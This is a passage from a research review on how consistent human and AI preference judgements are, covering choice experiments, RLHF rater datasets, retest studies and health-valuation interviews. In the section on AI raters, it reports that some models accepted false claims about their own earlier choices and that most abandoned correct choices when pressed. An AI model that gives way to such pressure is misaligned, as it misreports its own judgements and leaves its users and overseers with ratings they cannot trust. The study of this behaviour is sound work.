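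This analysis works because the experimenter chose the menus. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro, 2025) reports that testing for incomplete preferences becomes computationally hard when researchers cannot choose the menus.

### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly whether they could rank two options. Their 639 online participants compared each of 25 gambles on the word of the day with two reference gambles. In each comparison, they could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that an algorithm would learn from their answers, leaving out any "I don't know", and then choose between two other gambles on their behalf.

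Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Even those who used the answer gave it an average of 3.3 times in 50. Participants seem to have distinguished not knowing from indifference. Almost everyone said "exactly the same" when comparing a reference gamble with itself, while people tended to say "I don't know" about gambles that were relatively far apart. They also took longest to give that answer, which suggests they weren't trying to save effort. A wish for flexibility doesn't explain the answer either, because it wouldn't have given them another chance to choose later.

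The same participants also answered every question without the last two options. Their choices broke transitivity far more often without these options, and the comparisons they had marked as equal or unknown accounted for about a third of the violations. So even in an experiment designed to detect incomparability, most of the violations from forced choices had some other source.

Nielsen and Rigotti argue that people's preferences are incomplete more often than they report. They found that 95% of participants stated a clear preference in one part of the experiment and the opposite preference in the other, and they interpret these reversals as incompleteness that people don't recognise. But occasional mistakes could easily produce that figure. If each answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, someone who answers 50 questions twice has about a 95% chance of contradicting herself at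 least once. The reversals did cluster on the questions that other participants had said they couldn't answer. That fits unrecognised incompleteness, but people also make more mistakes on hard questions.

The experiment also tested whether people were unsure about the odds or about their own attitude to risk. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The share who said it was about the same when the researchers told people the probability. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that the main cause was imprecise tastes, so more information about the odds would have done little to help.

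### Leaving it to chance

Cettolin and Riedl used unknown odds in a test much like the small-improvement test. Participants chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if they drew their chosen colour. One urn's mixture was unknown, while the other's was known and changed in steps of five balls over 21 questions. Participants could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick for them. Anyone who considers the unknown urn exactly as good as a known one with 45 winning balls should prefer a known urn with 50 to the unknown one, so she should leave the choice to chance at most once.

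About half of the participants chose the random option more than once. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone did. This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Laziness is also unlikely, because the random option was just as easy to click in both versions.

Different measures may explain why this result seems to conflict with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that known odds made little difference. Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who said "I don't know" even once in 50 comparisons, while Cettolin and Riedl looked for people who repeatedly left the choice to chance. Many people may be unable to make an occasional comparison even when they know the odds, and some may be unable to make a whole range of comparisons when they don't.

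People don't necessarily contradict themselves more when the odds are unknown. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compared two experiments in which people divided money among three assets. Their choices were about equally consistent with maximizing utility whether or not they knew all the odds. However, these participants could spread their money so that the unknown odds hardly mattered, which people choosing between two urns can't do without a random device such as a coin.

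This points to hedging as a rival explanation, since someone with complete preferences may like to spread her risk between an unknown urn and a known one. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) describes a further experiment with a task designed to separate the two explanations. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, the task measured whether people would pay a small amount to randomize. Someone who values randomizing should pay, but someone who only wants to avoid ranking the urns has no reason to. About half of the people who had repeatedly left the choice to chance behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The rest fitted both descriptions.

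In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) calculated the most that hedging could explain. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They could bet on the left shape, the right shape or any random mixture of the two. They also compared each bet with lotteries that offered a known chance of the same prize. For each bet, they gave either one probability at which they would switch to the lottery or a range of probabilities within which a coin flip should choose between the two.

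Suppose a student's range for each shape runs from 45% to 55%. When the lottery has a 55% chance of winning, she would rather flip a coin between the left bet and the lottery than take the lottery, and the same goes for the right bet. If she likes hedging, she should also be happy to flip another coin to decide which of those two coin flips to use. This gives her the lottery half the time and an equal chance of either bet the other half. Since exactly one bet wins, her overall chance of winning is ½ × 55% + ½ × 50% = 52.5%. She would be accepting a 52.5% chance in place of a 55% chance of the same prize, so a taste for hedging can't explain her answers.

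The students mixed the two bets in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those cases, their answers fitted indifference, with both bets valued at exactly 50%. Another 38% could be hedging, and the remaining 30% fitted neither. Halevy and colleagues regard the 30% as a minimum for incompleteness, because people who can't rank the bets may also give answers that look like hedging. But it includes any mistakes the students made, so it is a minimum only if mistakes were rare. Leaving out the three easiest rounds, and every student who got one of them wrong, lowers it to 26%.

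Students answered all three questions in a round together and could not postpone any of them, so a wish for flexibility doesn't explain these results. They also spent longer on the rounds where hedging couldn't explain their answers, a median of 40 seconds compared with 35, which suggests they weren't trying to save effort.

The researchers also showed each student a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. Students bet correctly 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, where they only had to compare one side, half the students valued both bets at 50%, and 32% gave a range for at least one bet. For the rectangles, where one could be taller and the other wider, 18% valued both bets at 50%, and 54% gave a range for at least one. If the students had only been able to pick a shape, their answers to the two pairs would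 have looked nearly the same.

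## How consistent are the people whose ratings train AI models?

Someone who rates AI outputs usually sees two responses to a prompt, picks the better one and never sees that pair again. Researchers can check how consistent such ratings are by comparing different raters' answers, asking the same rater again, or getting preferences by two methods, such as scoring responses one at a time and choosing between them.

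Most RLHF datasets can be used to measure whether raters agree with each other, but not whether each rater is consistent. Asking the same person about a pair again costs as much as asking about a new pair, and it adds little if preferences are stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the same person therefore rarely rates the same output twice.

### Agreement between raters

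In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, raters and researchers picked the same response 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that 50 new raters matched the recorded choices only 56% of the time.

Low agreement between raters needn't mean that any of them is inconsistent. If all raters have the same preferences but get a quarter of their answers wrong, two raters will agree 62.5% of the time. They will agree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but every pair of responses divides people three to one. Repeating the questions would distinguish the two cases, because the error-prone raters would match their own earlier answers 62.5% of the time, while the raters with different tastes would match theirs every time.

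Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people agreed closely when scoring 300 AI responses (average correlation 0.967). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people labelled texts. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with the more reliable labels and 0.28 in the other seven.

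Pooled preferences can be stable even when individual raters' preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of judgements about advertising in AI responses, reports a reliability of about 0.97 between random halves of its data. Independent errors cancel out in a large sample, so this figure doesn't show whether any one rater would give the same answer twice.

### Searching for accidental repeats

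Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which one person had happened to score nearly the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 AI models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might make to an AI model, and there were no responses to rate.

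Ghafouri and colleagues found the near-repeats with software that measures similarity of meaning, and called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both counts include many differences that aren't contradictions. Of the 136 pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, the person scored two different responses, one of which may have been better.

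Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs. That doesn't fit well with an overall rate of 20%. It is much closer to the 55% rate in their appendix, which is based on a larger set of 43,933 pairs selected with the same similarity threshold. PRISM showed people up to four responses to each opening prompt, so the larger set may consist mostly of pairs of responses to the same prompt.

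The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researcher expected. Only 113 observations (17%) had a gap of more than 15 points that went against the researcher's expectations. The prompts were judged equivalent in 82 of these, and the milder prompt got the higher score in the other 31.

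The three equivalent pairs provide the best evidence on wording.

| What both prompts asked about | Average score for each wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat all the large gaps as signs of constructed preferences, but the averages suggest that the gaps in the reactor pair and the app pair have different causes. One reactor prompt was about ignoring alarms and the other was about suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores differed by 15 points, so the wording probably shifted many people's scores in the same direction. With the app, individual scores changed about as much but the average hardly moved, which looks more like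 random error. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so it is unknown how large the gaps would have been with identical wording.

### Four classes of answer

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 65 PRISM pairs with identical prompts and responses and kept the 44 in which both responses came from the same AI model. They sorted these into four classes, which they think need different treatment in training.

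| Class | Meaning | Example of scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no real preference about the content | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | a judgement put together on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 (9%) |
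| Genuine preference | a real view that is not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 1 (2%) |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They acknowledge this, and also that the classification is a matter of interpretation.

The researchers interpreted each inconsistency largely by what the rater was scoring, asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on such content as non-attitudes. But most people would agree that a friendly reply to "Hello" is good. A rater who gives it a score as low as 10 may have moved the slider carelessly, or may think that trivial replies deserve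 low scores. Converse found his clearest non-attitudes on an abstract question about the role of government, where it is much easier to believe that people had no opinion.

The researchers diagnosed inattention only when someone gave a decent score to an obviously bad response. If someone carelessly gives a good response a low score, this method usually classifies the rating as a non-attitude. One person gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache, which could easily be a slip. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but someone who passes a check can still be careless later. The 57% probably includes many choice errors.

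People may have rated some of the repeated responses at the same time. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM showed people two responses from the same AI model, and short responses can come out identical. In one of the 44 cases, a person thanked the model and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned her earlier questions about investing. A reply that specific probably appeared twice on the same screen. Someone who sees two identical responses with separate sliders may assume she is supposed to rate them differently. The gap between her scores would then be a method effect, not evidence that her opinion changes from one day to the next.

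### Does it matter who the inconsistent raters are?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, dividing the variance of each person's scores for all prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of an equally large random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within the theme as across themes.

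This ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to very harmful, so a rater who distinguishes between mild and serious privacy questions will have a higher ratio, and count as less consistent, than one who gives them all an 80.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But if a person gives nearly every prompt on a grave theme a score close to 100, her scores on that theme can't vary much. Dividing by her overall variance only partly corrects for this, since her scores on milder themes can still vary freely. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the upper limit of the scale.

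The 18.6% figure also has problems. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 out of 150, which is close to the published figure.

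Most of the prompts were also borderline by design, so almost any change in who rates them will flip some verdicts. For example, dropping the more consistent raters flipped 11. A fair comparison would drop half the raters at random, but the simulation compared only the more consistent half, the less consistent half and the full group.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) deliberately retested some of its participants. People first compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

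| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| "much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Both | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few answers, the gap between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance, though it makes sense that strong preferences would be more stable. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may come from people who lost a preference without reversing it.

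If all the mismatches were independent errors, the flip-rate formula from Birnbaum's model would put the error rate at 20%. But people would also repeat 68% of their choices if, as in Converse's black-and-white model, they had firm preferences about some pairs (here 36%) and guessed on the rest. Two answers per pair aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger retest, though of moral choices, not AI outputs. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled.

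People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time. They were most stable when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less stable when the advantages were evenly divided. Someone who departs from her usual answer 20% of the time will contradict herself on 32% of repeated pairs, the same rate as the ten people who judged AI responses. Ordinary raters may do worse, because Keswani and colleagues excluded everyone who failed an attention check or completed fewer than three sessions. Fewer than a third of the 1,410 participants remained.

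Some of this instability was probably real change. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact from their choices in each session. The estimates agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which random errors alone would not cause if preferences stayed the same. Some people relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired and took a shortcut. The researchers concluded that choices alone can't show which.

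People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again much later in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. These raters clearly weren't guessing, although one point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

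Wu tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They did not report 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a response that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

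Wu sees this as evidence that raters construct their preferences. However, raters saw only one response on that page, so they may have forgotten which text they had chosen. A rater can forget the wording of a response and still choose it again when she sees both. Some raters who didn't notice a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu would have had to show them the original pairs again to find out whether their preferences were unstable.

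### Ratings against rankings

Two elicitation methods can also produce conflicting results for the same outputs. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgements of 500 pairs of AI responses. One group of workers scored each response from 1 to 7. A second group saw the responses in pairs and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item and found that the two methods gave different results for 59% of the pairs.

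Most of the disagreements between the two methods involved a tie. For 45% of the pairs, one method produced a preference and the other produced a tie. The methods produced opposite preferences for only 14%.

Different people did the scoring and the choosing, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people, and these aren't preference reversals like those at the Four Queens. To estimate how much, Bansal and colleagues' comparison of one worker's choices with the majority of three others is useful. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Agreement between the ratings and the rankings, calculated the same way, is 63.1%. So people who used different methods disagreed about as much as people who used the same one. The method may still have had an effect, because the ratings and rankings were both group verdicts, which should agree with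 each other more often than a group and an individual do.

Another part of the study suggests that the method did matter. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. They measured how much more often these picks beat a reference model's responses than randomly picked responses did. When people chose between responses, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored each response separately, the model trained on choices raised it by 4.3 points and the one trained on scores by 5.0. A developer could therefore reach a different conclusion about which reward model is better depending on whether she asked people to choose between responses or score them.

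### Are AI raters more consistent?

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and these models give very consistent ratings when the question stays the same. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels had an alpha of 0.99. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each annotated the same 50 research articles twice, and Claude's annotations were more reproducible, though not necessarily more accurate.

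Changing the form of the question is a harder test of consistency. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how 30 AI models chose between short-term and long-term options. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, some models gave the same answer less than half the time for periods of one to five years, which is less consistent than choosing at random. These models were often choosing an option because of its position.

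Bansal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 both score responses and choose between them, so the same rater used both methods. When neither method produced a tie, the two favoured different responses 38% of the time. Including disagreements that involved a tie, the methods disagreed on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4, both of which are now old models.

Wu told fifteen AI models that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike Wu's human raters, the models could look back at their earlier answers in the conversation. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly and then pressed the model to change it, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

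AI raters don't reproduce people's judgements well when those judgements are unreliable. In the seven text-labelling studies where people agreed least with each other, most of the AI models also agreed poorly with people, with an alpha of 0.29 to 0.44. An AI judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted users' strong preferences 60% of the time, even with access to their personal information. Users who came back repeated such preferences 74% of the time.

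AI models also make the classic preference reversal. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 were each given 28 pairs of gambles, with a P-bet and a $-bet in every pair. Each model chose between the two bets and named a selling price for each one, in separate sessions with no memory of its other answers. Choices and prices conflicted 48% of the time at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 31% of the time at their highest. The usual reversal, choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher, accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points.

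As with people, symmetric random error doesn't explain such a lopsided pattern. The models also rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better than the other, so they weren't just bad at comparing gambles. They may put more weight on the prize when they answer with an amount of money, as people seem to. But the experiments on people have been famous for fifty years, and the models may have learned the pattern from accounts of them in their training data.

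## When does consistency show that a question was asked well?

Researchers who find contradictions in people's answers can ask again in a different way. If they keep the same people and options, change only the elicitation method, and vary which method comes first, a clear fall in contradictions must come from the method. They can count contradictions without knowing what people really prefer, which makes consistency an attractive measure of a question's quality.

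Consistency is most convincing as a sign of a well-asked question when a contradiction is almost certainly a mistake. Few people have a reason to prefer a serious illness to a milder version of it. If many people's answers imply that preference, there was probably a problem with how they were asked.

### Retraining the interviewers

EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, so five digits describe each health state, from 11111 (no problems) to 55555 (extreme problems on every dimension). To compare treatments, health economists need a value for each state, which they get from interviews with the public. In a task called time trade-off, the respondent imagines ten years in a given state and says how many years in full health would be equally good.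 If she says six, the state is worth 0.6 to her. A second version lets her value a state as worse than death, down to −1. Interviewers explain both versions using the example of life in a wheelchair.

The first national studies in Spain and the Netherlands went badly, as Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues (2016) explain in *Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*. Some interviewers got systematically higher, lower or less consistent values than others. In Spain, interviewers skipped the worse-than-death part of the example in 71% of interviews, and 11 of the 32 interviewers recorded no value below zero.

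The EuroQol Group, which developed the questionnaire, began monitoring interviewers with software that logged every mouse click. The software flagged an interview if the interviewer skipped the worse-than-death example or spent less than three minutes on the explanation. It also flagged respondents who finished the ten valuations in under five minutes, or who valued 55555 at least 0.5 above their lowest-valued state. Interviewers with four flags in their first ten interviews had to retrain, and the researchers deleted those ten interviews. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan* describes much the same checks in a later study.

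Ramos-Goñi and colleagues compared the first studies with follow-up studies that used the monitoring.

| | Spain, first study | Spain, follow-up | Netherlands, first study | Netherlands, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged interviews | 87% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Average time on the wheelchair example | 132 seconds | 661 seconds | 433 seconds | 368 seconds |
| Respondents with a contradiction | 48.3% | 25.1% | 43.9% | 19.5% |

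People contradicted themselves if they valued one state above another that was at least as good on every dimension and better on one or more. The share who did so fell by about half in both countries.

However, the follow-up studies also had new respondents, recruited in a different way, and a handful of new interviewers. They added three practice questions and a screen on which respondents confirmed each answer. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues argue that monitoring caused at least some of the improvement, because contradictions also fell in the Netherlands, where the initial training was the same as before. But Dutch interviewers had mostly followed the protocol in the first study, and they spent slightly less time on the example in the second. Contradictions still fell by as many percentage points as in Spain, where the interviews had changed greatly. This suggests that much of the improvement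 came from something else that both follow-ups shared, such as the practice questions, the confirmation screen or the choice of respondents. One of the four flags was also for a severe contradiction, so deleting the interviews of poor interviewers could by itself have lowered the count.

The values for 55555 are better evidence that the Spanish question had improved, because the researchers can identify a specific fault in the interviews and the answers it distorted. In the first study, 39% of respondents put this state at or just above zero and 19% put it at or near −1. In the follow-up, the figures were 22% and 38%. Many people in the first study had never seen how to rate a state as worse than death, which seems to be why they stopped at zero.

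Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Employing quality control and feedback to the EQ-5D-5L valuation protocol*, compared the same 11 interviewers in Indonesia before and after a day of retraining. The share of flagged interviews fell from 59% to 4%. Severe contradictions fell from 6 in 98 interviews to 2 in 168, and the share of states valued at exactly zero fell from 28% to 4%. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, a study in China, also linked contradictions to the interviewer and the conduct of the interview, as well as to the respondent.

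The Indonesian interviewers' accounts show why cleaner data can be ambiguous. Some respondents believed that every word they spoke was a prayer, so they would not choose death over any illness. One interviewer told such a man that the interview was about his opinions, not his prayer to God, and reported that the man then gave "appropriate answers". He may have understood the task better, or set aside a conviction to please the interviewer.

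### Training people to fit a model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that their answers would suit the learning algorithm. Participants first learned how a vehicle driving around a grid was scored. It lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared pairs of short clips of the vehicle driving.

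There are at least two sensible rules for judging a clip. One is partial return, the total number of points scored in the clip. The other is regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available:

regret = Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

V\*(sₜ) is the most the driver can expect to score from position sₜ onwards, and Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) is the most she can expect after taking action aₜ there.

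Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its goal. In clip A, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, scoring −1. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and scores −3. A has the higher partial return. But the best total still possible is 40 points after A and 44 after B, so A has a regret of 4 and B has none. Under the usual random-choice formula, someone who judges by partial return picks A 88% of the time, while someone who judges by regret picks B 98% of the time.

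The researchers tried to move one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and compared both with a control group. They then trained a reward function on each group's answers and checked whether a vehicle that maximised that function would score close to the maximum.

| What the researchers changed | Rule they promoted | Did answers fit the rule better? | Did the learned rewards work better? |
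|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | partial return | yes | yes |
| | regret | yes | yes |
| Taught people the rule | partial return | yes | no, worse |
| | regret | yes | yes |
| Taught the rule in one game and tested it in another | partial return | yes | yes |
| | regret | no | yes |
| Reworded the question | partial return | slightly | yes |
| | regret | no clear change | yes |

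The display only demonstrates what is possible, since a developer who could calculate its numbers would already know the rewards and would not need to ask anyone. Teaching is practical but tiring. People who had learned to calculate regret in one game reported more trouble concentrating in the next, and did not follow the rule there. Rewording the question is the easiest change. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other participants saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

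The effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this would make people consider where each path ended as well as the points along the way. The only statistically significant shift was towards a different rule, regret.

These experiments measured how well answers fitted a rule, not how often people contradicted themselves, but they reveal a problem that applies to both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got similar groups of people who had learned the same scoring to follow two rules that often conflict. Someone who looked only at the fit would count both as successes. The last column of the table provides an independent check, which was possible because the researchers had set the scoring. In two rows, this check and the measure of fit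 give different results. People who had learned to judge by partial return followed the rule closely but produced worse rewards, while people trained to judge by regret and then tested on a new game followed the rule no more closely but produced better rewards. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so neither result is secure. No such check exists when people rate chatbot answers, because they haven't been given a scoring system to learn.

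### Consistency on demand

Some methods require people to be consistent. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for business and policy decisions, asks a judge how many times as important one criterion is as another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Her answers are perfectly consistent if they multiply correctly. If she rates commute as three times as important as rent, and rent as three times as important as size, she should rate commute as nine times as important as size.

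Saaty's consistency ratio measures how far a set of answers departs from this ideal:

consistency ratio = [ (λ − n) / (n − 1) ] / RI

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent under multiplication and is larger otherwise. RI is the average value of the part in square brackets when the answers are random. If the ratio is above 0.1, the usual advice is to have the judgements revised.

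With three criteria, λ = 1 + q^(1/3) + q^(−1/3), where q is the product of the first two answers divided by the third. Suppose the flat hunter from earlier says that commute is three times as important as rent, rent three times as important as size, and commute three times as important as size. Then q is 3 and λ is 3.136. With the commonly used RI of 0.58, her ratio is 0.12, so she has to revise. If she raises the last answer from 3 to 4, the ratio falls to 0.06 and she passes, with 61% of the total weight on commute. If she instead lowers the first answer from 3 to 2, the ratio falls to 0.05 and commute gets only 53%, so passing the test doesn't show which set of weights is hers.

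Even someone with perfectly coherent views can fail the consistency test. If she considers commute seven times as important as rent and rent five times as important as size, then she considers commute 35 times as important as size. The scale stops at 9, so she answers 9, and her consistency ratio is 0.18. The method creates this contradiction. She can pass only by misreporting her views, so a rule meant to improve her answers makes them less accurate.

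Sending judgements back can help people notice slips, as it did when people revised choices between gambles that broke rules they had accepted. But if people must be consistent to finish the task, their consistency is not evidence that the question was good. To find out whether the revision helped, a researcher would have to ask new questions later, without the ratio, and check whether the answers agreed with the revised weights.

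*Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population* reports a gentler version. After 100 respondents each valued ten health states, they saw the ranking their values implied and could remove any answer they thought was wrong. Forty removed at least one, and together they removed 67 of the 1,000 answers. They didn't have to reach a target or replace an answer with a more convenient one, so the removals are better evidence of mistakes than a revised consistency ratio would be. But the remaining answers will agree with one another partly because of the removals, so their consistency can't be used to judge the original questions.

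### Coherent answers from an arbitrary start

People can also give orderly answers without any pressure, even when those answers start from an irrelevant number. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Before the first valuation, participants saw an arbitrary number, which in some experiments came from their own social security number. This number strongly influenced what they said the first item was worth. Their later valuations followed the obvious differences in quality or quantity, so they seemed to come from stable preferences.

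Suppose one student has a low anchor and offers $10 for an ordinary bottle of wine and $15 for a better one. Another has a high anchor and offers $30 and $40. Both rank the better wine higher, and both would pass any test of transitivity. If they remember their first prices, they may also give the same answers next week. Because each student's answers are consistent, researchers can detect the anchor's effect only by comparing people with different anchors, and only if the anchors are unrelated to taste.

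Ariely and colleagues found that the effect did not fade as people gained experience with an item, that markets did not necessarily reduce it, and that it was not limited to cash prices. This counts against Plott's theory that people discover their preferences through practice. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it. If that is right, an anchor or a hint can affect whether a person wants something at all.

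How a person ranks options may still be informative when the values they give are not. Both students seem to prefer the better wine, so someone can use their answers to choose which bottle to serve, but not to determine whether the better bottle is worth $25 to them.

A rater may also consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Suppose both compare two replies to a man whose dog has died, one that explains how to arrange a cremation and one that consoles him. The first rater picks the practical reply and the second picks the consoling one. Each would make the same choice next month, so asking again would only make a researcher more confident that they have different values. But they might agree completely if they knew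 which kind of help the question was about.

To detect such misunderstandings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the instructions and checking for differential item functioning, a statistical sign that a question works differently for different groups. If two groups judge most things alike but diverge whenever the word "helpful" appears, they probably understand the word differently. A clearer question would fix this, whereas a real difference in values would mean treating the two groups separately.

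### Dropping people who fail

Many surveys include questions to catch inconsistent respondents, and researchers often delete the answers of those who fail. In discrete choice experiments, people choose between options that differ in several features, such as medicines with different prices and side effects. Common checks include repeating an earlier question and offering an option that is worse than another in every respect.

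Lancsar and Louviere (2006) object to this practice in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, asking whether it is "investigating or imposing preferences". They argue that some answers that fail the tests may be valid, so deleting them removes real preferences, makes the sample less representative and leaves less data to analyse. For instance, a person who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical medicines may take the price as a sign of quality. She fails the test because the researcher assumed she wouldn't make that inference.

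The reasons people give for their choices can help distinguish carelessness from irrationality. In a survey described in *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose the worse of two health programmes. One picked the more expensive programme and explained that it "costs less". The researchers considered such people careless rather than irrational, because their reasons made sense but didn't match the option they had ticked. Their answers to the other questions may well have been accurate.

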